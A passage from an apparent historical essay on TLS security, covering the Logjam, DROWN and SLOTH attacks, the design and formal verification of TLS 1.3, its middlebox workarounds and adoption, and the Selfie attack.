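Normal Diffie–Hellman exchanges in 2015 mostly used 1,024-bit primes, and these too were widely shared. An attacker who had done the precomputation for one of them would not need to alter any messages. Recording the traffic would be enough, and forward secrecy would not protect it. Adrian and colleagues estimated the share of servers whose typical connections would be exposed:

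| Precomputation completed for | Popular HTTPS sites, if the attacker also forces a downgrade | Popular HTTPS sites, by listening only | VPN servers (IKEv1), by listening only | SSH servers, by listening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512-bit primes | 8.4% | Almost none | None measured | None measured |
| The most common 1,024-bit prime | 37.1% | 17.9% | 66.1% | 25.7% |
| The ten most common 1,024-bit primes | 56.1% | 24.0% | 66.1% | 25.7% |

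A VPN, or virtual private network, carries an organisation's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. IKEv1 is one of the protocols that set up the tunnel's encryption keys. The figures for VPN and SSH servers refer to the same prime, but the most common prime on websites was different.

The researchers broke 512-bit exchanges and measured how many servers used each prime, but they did not break a 1,024-bit prime. Extrapolating from smaller computations, they estimated that this would take about six million core-years, or six million processor cores running for a year, and cautioned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. They estimated that purpose-built chips able to break one prime a year would cost roughly $13 million, down from their conservative 2015 estimate of hundreds of millions. They had also overestimated the work for 768-bit primes, predicting 37,000 core-years for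 a computation that another team completed in 2016 with about 5,000. The American agencies that do this work had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, so they could have afforded even the higher estimate.

The evidence that the NSA had done this is indirect. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a system that decrypts recorded VPN traffic. Its operators must send both sides of the opening handshake, and any password the two ends share, to high-performance computers that return the keys. An attacker breaking the Diffie–Hellman exchange would need exactly these inputs. Adrian and colleagues considered the match good but not conclusive, since the agency might have obtained the keys by other means. The documents also mention malicious software planted in routers, but that method does not require a recorded handshake.

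The researchers drew a different lesson from the 512-bit keys. The government had chosen key sizes that it expected only the NSA could break. After twenty years of better algorithms and faster computers, a university group could break them too, and the weakness then threatened Americans as much as anyone else.

### DROWN: attacking TLS through SSL 2.0

Netscape replaced SSL 2.0 in 1996, but the protocol was not officially deprecated until 2011 (CIO, *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers due to legacy SSLv2 support*). Wagner and Schneier had expected its flaws to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. In early 2016, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues scanned 36 million HTTPS servers and found that 17 per cent still accepted SSL 2.0 (*DROWN*, 2016). Security specialists had not regarded this as a threat, since modern browsers would never use SSL 2.0.

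DROWN does not require the browser to use it. The attacker records ordinary TLS connections that use RSA key transport, then connects to the server with SSL 2.0 and uses its replies as an oracle for Bleichenbacher's method. SSL 2.0 export suites suit this purpose because only 5 of the 16 bytes in the secret are encrypted. The browser sends the other 11 openly. The server also replies with a message encrypted under the new key before the other side has shown that it knows the secret. To test whether an RSA ciphertext has valid padding, the attacker does the following:

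1. Send the ciphertext to the server as an SSL 2.0 secret. Try all 2⁴⁰ possible values of the five hidden bytes, about a trillion, until one of them correctly decrypts the server's reply.
2. Send the same ciphertext in a new connection, and check whether the same five bytes decrypt the new reply.

If the padding is valid, the server obtains the same five bytes in both connections. If it is invalid, a correctly written server follows the standard defence against Bleichenbacher's attack and substitutes random bytes, which differ between the connections. In SSL 2.0, the defence therefore reveals whether the padding is valid.

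TLS secrets are 48 bytes long, so the attacker cannot submit a recorded one directly. Multiplying its ciphertext by a suitable fraction produces a message in the SSL 2.0 format for about one recorded connection in a thousand. The full attack takes about 40,000 connections to the server and 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions. Aviram and colleagues completed it in under eight hours on rented Amazon computers for $440. Decrypting one connection in a thousand may be enough, since any connection could contain the user's password or login cookie.

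Many organisations use the same RSA key on several servers. If an old email server accepts SSL 2.0, an attacker can use it to decrypt connections to a website with the same key, even if the web server supports only modern TLS. Including servers exposed only through a shared key raised the proportion of vulnerable HTTPS servers from 17 to 33 per cent, or 11.5 million machines.

Some operators were vulnerable although they believed they had switched SSL 2.0 off. OpenSSL's programmers had removed the SSL 2.0 cipher suites from the default list in 2010 but left the protocol code in place. A bug let a client select a suite that the server had not offered, so an attacker could still complete an SSL 2.0 handshake. Older versions of OpenSSL had another bug, present since at least 1998, which cut the attack to under a minute on one processor core, fast enough to hijack a live connection. The attacker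 could make the browser use RSA key transport even if the server preferred Diffie–Hellman. This faster attack worked against 26 per cent of HTTPS servers. A programmer had removed the second bug in March 2015 while fixing something else, without realising its importance.

### SLOTH: MD5 returns in TLS 1.2

The weak option behind SLOTH was newer than the export suites. A secure hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Researchers demonstrated the first collision for MD5 in 2005. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 combined MD5 with a stronger function, SHA-1, in their RSA signatures. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, instead let the two sides choose a single hash function, including MD5. *Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2017) estimates that the kind of collision SLOTH needed takes 2⁷⁷ hash computations for the old combination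 but only 2³⁹ for MD5 alone, which made the newer version about 275 billion times easier to attack in this respect.

Many engineers considered MD5 safe inside a handshake because signatures there cover fresh random numbers. They reasoned that an attacker would have to match the hash of a message someone else had chosen, which is still infeasible even for MD5. But published proofs about TLS relied on collisions being impossible, which was not true of MD5, so either the proofs relied on a stronger assumption than they needed or the engineers were wrong.

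Bhargavan and Leurent settled this with an attack on users who identify themselves with a client certificate. As in Triple Handshake, the user connects to a malicious server, which opens its own connection to, say, the user's bank. The user's program signs a hash of the handshake messages so far. Recipients ignore some fields in these messages if they do not recognise the contents. The malicious server fills such fields, where it controls them, with bytes chosen to give both handshakes the same MD5 hash. It then inserts the bank's replies into one handshake, so that both continue identically and the hashes stay equal. The user's signature is now valid on both connections, and the malicious server passes it to the bank.

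Finding a collision took an hour on a 48-core machine, and an attacker would need a new one for each connection. Few people would wait that long for a web page, but the standard Java client kept the connection open, and an unattended automated program might do the same. Posing as a website to its visitors would be much harder. An attacker might have to collect 2⁶⁴ of the site's signatures and then compute 2⁶⁴ hashes per connection, which the researchers thought only a very well-funded attacker might manage.

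About 31 per cent of the million most popular websites supported MD5 signatures. Firefox did not list them as supported, but a bug made it accept them anyway. According to The Register (2016), the researchers named the attack SLOTH partly as a comment on laziness in removing old cryptography from protocols. Software makers had begun to reject MD5 in certificates after other researchers used a collision to forge a certificate, but had left it in the handshake.

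### Who could remove the old options

TLS 1.1 dropped the export suites, but servers continued to support TLS 1.0, which still included them. The code stayed in the libraries, and servers kept their old settings until somebody changed them. The IETF could prohibit an option but could not disable it on servers already in use, and operators who ignored the prohibition noticed no difference. Adding better algorithms did not help as long as an attacker could force a connection to use the weakest one available or, as with DROWN, use SSLv2 connections to attack a TLS connection.

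Browser makers had more power because they controlled one end of almost every web connection. After Logjam, the main browsers began to reject short primes, and Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie–Hellman in favour of elliptic curves. The new rules protected users even on sites whose operators had done nothing. Sites that supported nothing better lost visitors, which gave their operators a reason to upgrade that no standard had provided. Firefox also stopped accepting MD5 signatures from servers.

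This power had limits. A browser that refuses working sites annoys its users, and Aviram and colleagues observed that software makers generally gave up compatibility only after someone had demonstrated a practical attack. Software makers removed weak algorithms one at a time, although cryptographers had often seen signs of trouble years earlier. Rejecting 512-bit primes also left the shared 1,024-bit primes in use. Browser makers had already removed SSL 2.0, but that did not protect their users against DROWN. OpenSSL's programmers changed the library so that an operator could no longer configure a vulnerable TLS server, but each operator still had to install the new version, including on any forgotten email server that shared the website's key.

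## 2014 to 2018: designing and analysing TLS 1.3 before release

In the spring of 2014 the TLS Working Group began drafting a new version of the protocol, and this time it asked researchers to attack the drafts before anyone relied on them. The group removed most of the features that earlier attacks had exploited. Researchers proved that successive drafts had most of the properties the designers wanted. They also found a way to impersonate users, in time for the group to block it before release.

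### Two cycles of standardisation

Van der Merwe and Paterson call the process behind TLS 1.2 and earlier versions design-release-break-patch. The working group published a standard, researchers broke it, and the group responded with an extension, a recommendation or a change to the next version. TLS 1.3 instead followed design-break-fix-release. The group published successive drafts, reaching the 26th in March 2018, and changed the design as researchers reported problems.

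Under the older cycle, researchers gained most by publishing a dramatic attack on a protocol already in use, so users were already exposed when the research appeared. Researchers could earn similar rewards under the new cycle because leading conferences accepted papers about the drafts. Most of these papers reported that a draft was secure. Van der Merwe attributes this to researchers' growing awareness of how much depended on TLS. Another likely reason is that the group had already removed the weakest parts. Van der Merwe helped analyse two of the drafts, so this favourable account of the process comes from a participant.

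The working group could not easily have adopted the new cycle in 2008. Few academics took part in its work. Few engineers thought attacks on TLS were practical enough to justify urgent changes until the renegotiation attack, BEAST and CRIME. Proof methods were also immature. A 2008 proof covered only unauthenticated key exchange. Another, from 2010, left out the encryption of the Finished messages and assumed a much stronger form of RSA encryption than TLS used.

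The Finished messages made TLS 1.2 particularly hard to prove secure. Under the standard definition, a key exchange is secure if an attacker cannot tell the session key from a random string. In TLS 1.2 the two sides encrypt their Finished messages with the same keys as their data. An attacker who is given a candidate key can try it on a recorded Finished message, and if the message decrypts properly, the key is genuine. TLS 1.2 therefore fails the definition even if nobody can work out the key. In 2012 Jager and colleagues avoided this problem by defining security for the handshake and the record layer together. Other researchers extended this work to more types of handshake, and miTLS and better automated tools followed.

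Immature tools explain only part of the delay. The working group could have replaced the RSA padding format or the order of encryption and authentication years earlier, without any new method of proof. Van der Merwe observes that people who worked on TLS repeatedly wanted to see a working attack before adopting a safer design.

Speed was another reason for a new version. In 2013 Google engineers published the encryption design for QUIC, a faster way to carry web traffic. It let a browser send data to a server it had contacted before without first waiting for a reply, which put pressure on the working group to make TLS faster too.

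### The new handshake

A TLS 1.3 connection between a browser and a server that have not communicated before works as follows:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello with a random number, the versions and cipher suites it supports, and one or more Diffie–Hellman public values. It has to guess which groups the server will accept, a group being a standard prime and base or a standard elliptic curve.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello that contains its choices, its own random number and its own public value. Both sides can now compute the shared secret and derive keys for the rest of the handshake.
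3. The server encrypts its remaining handshake messages with these keys. They include its certificate, a signature over all the handshake messages up to that point, and a Finished message containing a MAC over the same messages and the signature.
4. The browser checks the signature and the MAC, replies with its own Finished message and can send its first request along with it.

If the browser guesses wrongly in step 1, the server names a group it accepts and the browser tries again, which adds a round trip. Both sides include the failed attempt in their record of the handshake, so an attacker cannot tamper with that attempt unnoticed.

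Encrypting the certificate hides the server's identity from someone who only listens, but an attacker can still learn it by connecting to the server and asking for the certificate. A user's certificate is better protected, because the browser sends it only after verifying the server.

### The key schedule

The key schedule is the procedure that turns shared secrets into working keys. In TLS 1.3 it uses HKDF, a function Krawczyk designed, which has two operations. Extract mixes a new secret into an existing one. Expand computes a separate key for each purpose from a secret, a label and a hash of the handshake messages so far. Rescorla uses Expand to build an operation called Derive-Secret.

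The main sequence has three stages:

early secret = Extract(0, pre-shared key)

handshake secret = Extract(early secret\*, Diffie–Hellman secret)

main secret = Extract(handshake secret\*, 0)

The asterisk means that the two sides first apply Derive-Secret to the value. A pre-shared key is a secret they already have, usually from an earlier connection. If they have none, they use a string of zeros in its place. From each stage they derive keys for different purposes:

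| Starting secret | Purpose of the derived keys | Handshake messages in the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Early secret | Data sent with the browser's first message | ClientHello |
| Handshake secret | The rest of the handshake | ClientHello to ServerHello |
| Main secret | Ordinary data | ClientHello to the server's Finished |
| Main secret | Resuming the session later | ClientHello to the browser's Finished |

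The labels keep keys for different purposes separate. For example, the browser's data keys come from the label "c ap traffic" and the server's from "s ap traffic". The hash ties each key to one handshake because it includes both sides' random numbers once exchanged, so two connections that start from the same pre-shared key still have different data keys.

Derive-Secret is also designed to be impossible to reverse, so an attacker who steals the handshake keys cannot work back to the handshake secret and then derive the data keys. The two sides now encrypt their Finished messages with handshake keys instead of data keys, so an attacker can no longer use those messages to test a candidate data key. The possibility of that test had complicated proofs about TLS 1.2.

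### What changed, and which attacks it addressed

Most of the changes correspond to attacks on earlier versions:

| Change in TLS 1.3 | Problem it addresses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No RSA key transport | Padding oracles in the handshake; later decryption with a stolen server key | Bleichenbacher's attack, DROWN |
| No CBC mode | Padding oracles in the record layer; predictable starting values | Lucky 13, POODLE, BEAST |
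| No RC4 | Biased keystreams | The RC4 attacks of 2013 and 2015 |
| No compression in TLS | Secrets revealed by message length | CRIME |
| No renegotiation | Joining an attacker's data to a user's | The renegotiation attack, Triple Handshake |
| Server signs the whole handshake so far | Reusing a signature with a different cipher suite | Logjam, the 1996 cipher-suite attack |
| No custom Diffie–Hellman groups | Weak or malicious primes | Logjam, Triple Handshake |
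| No MD5 signatures in the handshake | Hash collisions | SLOTH |
| Downgrade markers | Forcing two up-to-date programs to use an old version | POODLE's first step |
| Separate handshake and data keys | Mixed use of keys, which complicated proofs | No practical attack |

These changes protect only connections that use TLS 1.3, and most servers had to keep supporting older versions. The downgrade markers partly address this. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to use TLS 1.2, it replaces the last eight bytes of its random number with a fixed pattern. The first seven bytes spell DOWNGRD, and the eighth depends on the version chosen. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 should never see this pattern unless somebody has tampered with its greeting, so it ends the connection if the pattern appears.

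An attacker cannot simply erase the marker if the older version uses fresh Diffie–Hellman values, because the server signs both random numbers. This signature protects the marker even if the attacker can forge a Finished message. RSA key transport in TLS 1.2 has no such signature, so there the marker adds no protection beyond what the Finished messages already provide.

### Sending data before the server replies

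Zero round-trip time, or 0-RTT, was the one addition that deliberately weakened security. A browser that has a pre-shared key from an earlier visit can use it to encrypt a request and send the request with its ClientHello. The server can then start work on the request without waiting for a round trip.

Both sides derive the key for this early data before the server has contributed anything new. As a result, the data may lack forward secrecy, because someone who records it and later steals the pre-shared key can decrypt it. This also lets an attacker replay the data. Suppose a user's banking app sends an order to transfer £100 as early data. The attacker cannot read or alter the order, but can copy the encrypted message and send it to another of the bank's servers. If that server does not know that the first has already accepted the message, the bank may make the transfer twice. Replaying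 ordinary data fails because each server chooses a new random number, which changes the keys.

Rescorla describes several defences. A server can accept each session ticket, the token that identifies a pre-shared key, only once, or it can remember recent ClientHello messages and reject duplicates. Both methods work well for a single server, but a large website may run thousands around the world, and keeping a shared record up to date takes time, which 0-RTT is supposed to save. Servers can also reject messages more than about ten seconds old, but this is not enough by itself, because a fast attacker could send a very large number of copies in that time.

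TLS cannot prevent another form of duplication, in which the browser itself sends the request again. An attacker delivers the early data to one group of servers and also sends the ClientHello to a second group, which has no record of the session and requires a normal handshake. The browser then treats its early data as rejected and may repeat the request over the new connection.

Replaying a request can do harm even if the request does not move money. An attacker could replay a "delete" command so that it takes effect after a later "create" command. They could also replay a request to a server that keeps temporary copies of popular pages, then check which page it has just stored to learn what the user requested.

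The working group knew about these weaknesses and accepted them for the sake of speed, but it set rules to limit the danger. TLS libraries have to leave 0-RTT off unless an application asks for it, and the designers of each application protocol have to specify which requests are safe to repeat. Application programmers therefore have a security duty that they may misunderstand, as TLS programmers had misunderstood the instructions for hiding padding errors. A website can avoid the risk completely by leaving 0-RTT off, and its handshake will still be faster than under TLS 1.2.

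### Two kinds of proof

Researchers used two main methods to analyse the drafts. In symbolic analysis, as in the work of Mitchell and colleagues and of Paulson in the 1990s, messages are abstract expressions instead of strings of bits. Van der Merwe gives the rule for encryption as

dec(enc(m, k), k) = m

In the model, a message m encrypted with key k is written enc(m, k), and decrypting it with k gives back m. The attacker can intercept, store, combine and resend messages, but can perform only the operations that rules like this one allow. Without k, the attacker learns nothing from enc(m, k), not even the length of m. This assumption of perfect cryptography lets a computer explore very complicated combinations of events, but it also excludes attacks such as CRIME and Bleichenbacher's from the model.

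To use Tamarin, the program that van der Merwe and colleagues used, researchers write the protocol as rules that describe each step a client, server or attacker can take. They then state a property, such as that the attacker does not know the session key if a client completes a handshake with a server whose private key the attacker has not stolen. Tamarin starts from a hypothetical violation of the property and works backwards through all the ways it could have happened. If every path leads to a contradiction, the property holds for any number of clients, servers and sessions, not just for a small model like the one Mitchell and colleagues searched.

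Tamarin's backward search could run forever, because a client can resume a session, then resume the resumed session, and so on without limit. The researchers prevented this by first proving by induction that every chain of resumptions starts with an initial handshake, a result Tamarin could then use in later proofs.

Computational analysis treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program that runs in a realistic time. It aims to show that an attack has only a negligible chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. The usual argument is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a solution to one of those problems.

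The earlier Diffie–Hellman example, with the prime 23, the base 5 and the public values 8 and 17, illustrates the idea. Suppose somebody has a program that can tell a real TLS session key from a random one. A cryptographer receives 8, 17 and a third number, and must decide whether the third number is the true shared secret, 12, or a random value. They simulate a handshake for the program, using 8 and 17 as the public values and deriving the session key from the third number. If the program classifies the key as real, the third number is probably 12. Experts believe that no ordinary computer can solve this problem when the numbers are large. If they are right, the program cannot exist. A full proof needs similar arguments for the signature, the hash function and the key schedule.

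A computational proof can capture details that symbolic analysis leaves out, but cryptographers usually write these proofs by hand and often analyse one type of handshake at a time. Symbolic models are easier to recheck after a change, which mattered because the working group revised TLS 1.3 so often that an analysis could be out of date within months.

### From draft 5 to draft 10

Two teams published computational analyses of draft 5. Dowling and colleagues showed that the record layer could safely use the keys from the handshake. Kohlweiss and colleagues reached positive results with another method, and reported that the separation between the handshake and the record layer made their analysis easier.

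Draft 7 then changed the core of the handshake, so these results no longer applied directly. The new design drew on OPTLS, a protocol that Krawczyk and Wee had created as a theoretical basis for TLS 1.3 and analysed themselves. OPTLS was simple enough to prove secure and supported both pre-shared keys and 0-RTT.

OPTLS assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie–Hellman value, but almost all real certificates contained signing keys instead. The working group first considered letting a server sign a Diffie–Hellman value and reuse it for some time. An attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could then have signed a value of their own and impersonated the server for as long as the signature remained valid. The group therefore made the signature cover fresh values from the client, so that each signature is valid for only one connection. This requires the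 server to create a new signature for every full handshake.

By draft 10 the client and server could combine ordinary handshakes, pre-shared keys, resumption and 0-RTT in many ways. Analysing each mode separately would have repeated the mistake that had allowed the Triple Handshake attack. Li and colleagues studied the combinations with a computational method and found draft 10 secure. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe studied them with Tamarin, using a model that took about six person-months. They proved that session keys stayed secret, that client and server agreed on whom they were talking to, and that forward secrecy held with any number of sessions.

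### The attack on planned client authentication

Cremers and colleagues then added to their model a feature that the working group was planning for draft 11. It would let a server ask for a user's certificate after the handshake, as websites had previously done through renegotiation. Unlike draft 10, the proposal allowed this on connections that used a pre-shared key. With this change, the researchers could no longer prove that the server knew who the client was, and when they examined where the proof failed, they found an attack.

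The attack involves a user named Alice, a malicious server run by Charlie, and an honest server named Bob. Alice thinks Charlie's server is an ordinary website and is willing to identify herself there with her certificate.

1. **First connections.** Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection produces a different pre-shared key for later use. Bob gives Charlie an identifier for their key, and Charlie gives Alice the same identifier for hers.
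2. **Resumption.** Alice reconnects to Charlie and sends the identifier with a new random number. Charlie sends the same identifier and number to Bob. Bob answers with his own random number, which Charlie passes to Alice. The Finished messages depend on the pre-shared keys, so Charlie cannot simply forward them. But Charlie knows both keys and can compute the right Finished messages for each connection.
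3. **Authentication.** Charlie asks Bob for a protected page, and Bob requests a certificate. Charlie sends the request on to Alice. Alice signs a hash of the handshake messages and returns the signature with her certificate. Charlie forwards both to Bob.

Bob accepts the signature because the hash covers the identifier and the two random numbers, which are the same on both connections, but not the Finished messages, which differ. A resumed handshake also contains no server certificate that could have revealed the difference between the connections. Bob now believes he is connected to Alice, but Charlie has the keys, so Charlie can read whatever Bob sends to Alice and give Bob orders in Alice's name. This attack would have been worse than Triple Handshake, in which the malicious server lost access to the connection once the user had authenticated.

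The repair added the server's Finished message to what Alice signs. That message depends on the pre-shared key, so her signature for Charlie's connection is no longer valid for Bob's. A member of the working group had already proposed a change like this for other reasons, but according to van der Merwe, the group had not known about the attack or realised that the change was essential. Draft 11 introduced the feature with the repair included.

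### Workshops and later drafts

In February 2016, shortly before draft 12, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards, hosted a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?" (TRON) for working group members, researchers and programmers. The programme included the results on draft 10, and Bhargavan and colleagues presented ProScript, a version of TLS in JavaScript from which they could extract a model for ProVerif. They also pointed out the danger of combining certificates with pre-shared keys. Another group suggested ways to make the protocol simpler to implement. The discussions influenced later drafts, and further meetings followed in 2016 and 2017.

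Bhargavan and colleagues then analysed draft 18 with two programs, ProVerif for the symbolic model and CryptoVerif for the computational one. Unlike most other studies, theirs included weak algorithms and older versions of TLS, so they could test the defences against downgrades. They found that the draft met its security goals, and they described how an attacker could replay early data from an authenticated client. The working group had never promised to prevent replays, so it responded by adding warnings.

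Cremers and colleagues, joined by Jonathan Hoyland, built a much more detailed Tamarin model of draft 21. It used up to 21 rules for an initial handshake, compared with five in the earlier model. Checking everything took about a week on a machine with 48 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. The draft listed eight security properties for the handshake, and the researchers proved six, one with an exception. They did not prove that the handshake protects the two sides' identities. They also did not prove that it protects against downgrades, because their model included neither weak algorithms nor older versions of the protocol.

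The exception concerned clients that identify themselves with a certificate. A server can ask for a certificate, reject it without telling the client, and continue the connection. The client then cannot tell whether the server treats it as authenticated. Van der Merwe gives the example of a server that stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client that wrongly assumes the server has accepted its certificate might send sensitive data, which the server writes to the log.

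The working group knew about this problem before release and decided not to fix it. Rescorla instead tells programmers that an application has to send its own confirmation if the client needs to know. The problem does not break any property the protocol is supposed to have, but the same kind of gap between what a protocol guarantees and what an application assumes had made Triple Handshake possible.

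### What the proofs do not cover

Each proof covers a model of a draft, but real connections also depend on things outside the model, including the code that implements the standard. A mistake in that code can cause a failure like FREAK even if the protocol is sound. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues narrowed this gap by writing and verifying an implementation of draft 19's record layer. They added it to miTLS and showed that it worked with Chrome and Firefox, but most people use libraries without such proofs.

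Good random numbers are also necessary. Rescorla suggests using separate generators for public values and secret keys, because a faulty generator's public output can help an attacker predict the keys, as happened with Netscape's browser.

The proofs on the drafts also mostly leave out side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory use or other physical effects. TLS 1.3 has no specific defences against them, but its design makes them easier to avoid. The receiver can pass each record to a single authenticated-encryption routine, which specialists can write so that it always takes the same time. The receiver also gives the same error whenever decryption fails. TLS 1.3 lets the sender hide a message's true length with encrypted padding, but an attacker may still be able to estimate the length from the time the receiver takes to process the message. Without padding, the sizes of encrypted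 records can reveal, for instance, which film from a known catalogue somebody is watching.

An operator's settings can undermine a sound protocol too. A proof about TLS 1.3 does not show that a server is secure if the server also accepts older versions, especially with the same private key. Rescorla therefore asks programmers to check that they have completely removed SSL, RC4, export ciphers and MD5 signatures from any configuration that supports TLS 1.3.

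Authentication also depends on the certificate authorities. If one of them mistakenly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a thief, the thief can complete a valid TLS 1.3 handshake in the bank's name. The handshake proves that the server holds the private key matching the certificate, but it cannot detect that the certificate was issued to the wrong party.

Finally, the mathematical assumptions may be wrong. Nobody has proved that the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, although many experts have tried and failed to find a fast solution. If somebody found one, a reduction to the problem would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the protocol is secure. SLOTH had already shown that earlier proofs about TLS relied on a false assumption about hash collisions.

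### Foresight or experience

The history of TLS 1.3 can be read as foresight replacing trial and error. The working group chose some features partly because they made proofs easier. One was the separation of handshake and data keys, which no practical attack had shown to be necessary. Researchers found the attack on client authentication by calculation, before any website had used the feature. Unlike earlier versions, TLS 1.3 went through several independent analyses before its release.

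But the table of changes also supports a different reading, that the new protocol is mainly a product of twenty years of failures. Almost every feature the group removed had played a part in a published attack. Researchers had developed their methods by trying, and sometimes failing, to prove older versions secure. Cremers and colleagues tested combinations of handshakes because Triple Handshake had shown that they could be dangerous, and they found a closely related attack.

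Measurements on real networks also shaped the design. They showed that many firewalls and similar devices mishandled TLS 1.3 connections. The working group therefore let browsers and servers disguise the handshake as a resumed TLS 1.2 session, with a version field still set to 1.2 and ChangeCipherSpec messages that no longer do anything. Mathematical models of the protocol did not include these devices' faults, so finding the problem required trying the new version on the internet.

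The second reading explains more of the design, but many of the failures were predictable. Wagner and Schneier described the weakness behind Logjam in 1996, Krawczyk showed the danger of TLS authenticating data before encrypting it in 2001, and Kelsey described compression leaks in 2002. The working group could have learned of these problems from published research, without seeing users at risk. But it took the wave of working attacks between 2009 and 2014 before enough people would accept the drawbacks of abandoning old features.

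Even with this analysis, the working group went through more than two dozen drafts, and researchers broke one of its proposals along the way. But mistakes were now easier to fix. To repair the flaw that Cremers and colleagues found, the group had to change a draft, whereas repairing Triple Handshake meant updating browsers and servers that people were already using, on both sides of a connection.

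## 2018 to December 2026: TLS 1.3 in use

TLS 1.3 was almost finished by the summer of 2017, but the IETF did not publish it until August 2018. Browser makers spent much of the year in between finding out why so many trial connections failed. The failures came from servers and network equipment that could not handle an unfamiliar version of TLS. Since the release, researchers have found few faults in the protocol itself. The most serious new doubts arose in late 2026 and concern the mathematics behind some of the algorithms that protect the internet.

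### Why servers and networks rejected TLS 1.3

Each version of TLS has a two-byte number that continues the numbering of SSL. SSL 3.0 was (3, 0), TLS 1.0 was (3, 1), TLS 1.2 was (3, 3), and the designers gave TLS 1.3 the number (3, 4). A browser put the newest version it supported in its ClientHello, and a server that supported only an older version was supposed to reply with that version. A server that got this step wrong still worked until a newer version appeared, so programmers had no sign of the mistake, as Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*.

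By mid-2016 the drafts had settled on the version number (3, 4), and scans showed that more than 3 per cent of servers disconnected when they received it. When TLS 1.2 had caused the same problem, browser makers had made their browsers retry with older versions, which POODLE exploited. Firefox had dropped these retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, and neither team wanted to bring them back.

David Benjamin, a Google engineer, proposed leaving the old version field at (3, 3) permanently. The browser would instead list the versions it supported in an extension, an optional field that servers should ignore if they do not recognise it. The working group adopted this in draft 16, and most servers then accepted the new greeting.

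In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and many connections failed. Some people could reach every website with TLS 1.2 but none with TLS 1.3. The cause was middleboxes, devices such as corporate firewalls that inspect traffic between browser and server. Their programmers had tested them on existing traffic, where certain fields had looked the same for twenty years. When TLS 1.3 removed those fields, the devices blocked the connection.

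In October 2017 Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put two options to the working group. Browsers could go back to retrying with TLS 1.2, or the group could make TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2. The Chrome team was already testing the second, using an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. The disguise has several parts:

- The browser sends a session identifier that it has made up, and the server repeats it. In TLS 1.2 this means that the two sides are resuming a session, so a middlebox does not expect to see a certificate.
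- Each side can send a dummy ChangeCipherSpec message. A middlebox that sees one assumes that everything after it is encrypted and lets it through.
- The hello messages still contain a compression field, although TLS 1.3 has no compression, and both give the version as (3, 3).

The tests compared how often connections failed with and without the disguise:

| Test in 2017 | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, draft 18 | TLS 1.3, disguised |
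|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome connecting to Gmail | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
| Firefox connecting to Cloudflare | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Later Chrome experiment | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |
| Later Firefox experiment | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The last row is the best evidence, because every browser in that experiment tried all three variants. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports results from about 160,000 users of a test version of Firefox. Each browser made five attempts with each variant, in random order, and counted a variant as working if any attempt succeeded. The difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised version was no larger than chance would produce. The group put the changes into draft 22. These changes did not affect the cryptography, so the existing proofs remained relevant.

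Sullivan compares an unused option in a protocol to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. Benjamin's remedy, GREASE, makes browsers include random meaningless values wherever a server is supposed to ignore what it does not recognise, so a programmer whose server rejects them finds out at once. GREASE cannot catch every fault. Some Canon printers failed with TLS 1.3 because their software, from RSA Security, used extension number 40 for an experimental feature called Extended Random, and TLS 1.3 had assigned the same number to its Diffie–Hellman values. The working group moved the TLS 1.3 extension to another number. Böck adds in *The Rocky Road to TLS 1.3* that Extended Random made it much easier to exploit a random number generator in which the NSA had planted a back door.

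### Adoption and the end of older versions

Once the disguise worked, browsers and large hosting companies adopted TLS 1.3 quickly. By mid-2025 about three-quarters of the popular websites in SSL Pulse, a monthly survey, supported it. Almost all the surveyed sites supported TLS 1.2, and roughly a quarter still accepted TLS 1.0. The main browsers had stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, and the IETF formally deprecated both in March 2021. Accepting them gains a server almost no visitors, but many operators have never changed the setting.

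Some organisations had reasons to resist TLS 1.3. Banks record traffic inside their own networks and decrypt it with copies of their servers' private keys to look for fraud and faults. With forward secrecy, those keys can't decrypt the recorded traffic. A banking association asked the working group to keep RSA key transport, which the drafts had dropped about a dozen versions earlier. Paterson refused, saying the group was trying to build a more secure internet. After the group rejected several proposals for a monitoring mode, the industry went to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a variant in which the server reuses its Diffie–Hellman secret and can share it with monitoring equipment.

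Industrial equipment is harder to upgrade. Gutmann's talk *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body* describes control systems that stay in service for 10 to 20 years or more. In 2016 he proposed a profile of TLS 1.2 for such devices, listing the options known to be safe. The IETF asked him to wait until TLS 1.3 was finished and eventually rejected the profile. Gutmann is angry about the dispute, and his talk gives only his side. But his complaint that browser companies dominate the working group fits the history of TLS 1.3, whose designers relied on software that updates itself every few weeks.

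### Selfie and other findings after release

In 2019 the cryptographers Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published the first attack on TLS 1.3 after its release. They called it Selfie. It affects machines that authenticate each other with an external pre-shared key, which an administrator has installed on both in advance, and use no certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob are two such machines, and each can act as client or server:

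1. Alice, acting as a client, opens a connection to Bob. Her ClientHello names the shared key and contains a MAC computed with it.
2. The attacker intercepts the message and sends it back to Alice, who also accepts connections as a server.
3. Alice's server software recognises the key, finds the MAC correct and replies. The attacker passes the reply to her client software.
4. Both sides of the connection have the right key, so both Finished messages are correct. Alice believes she has reached Bob, but she is connected to herself.

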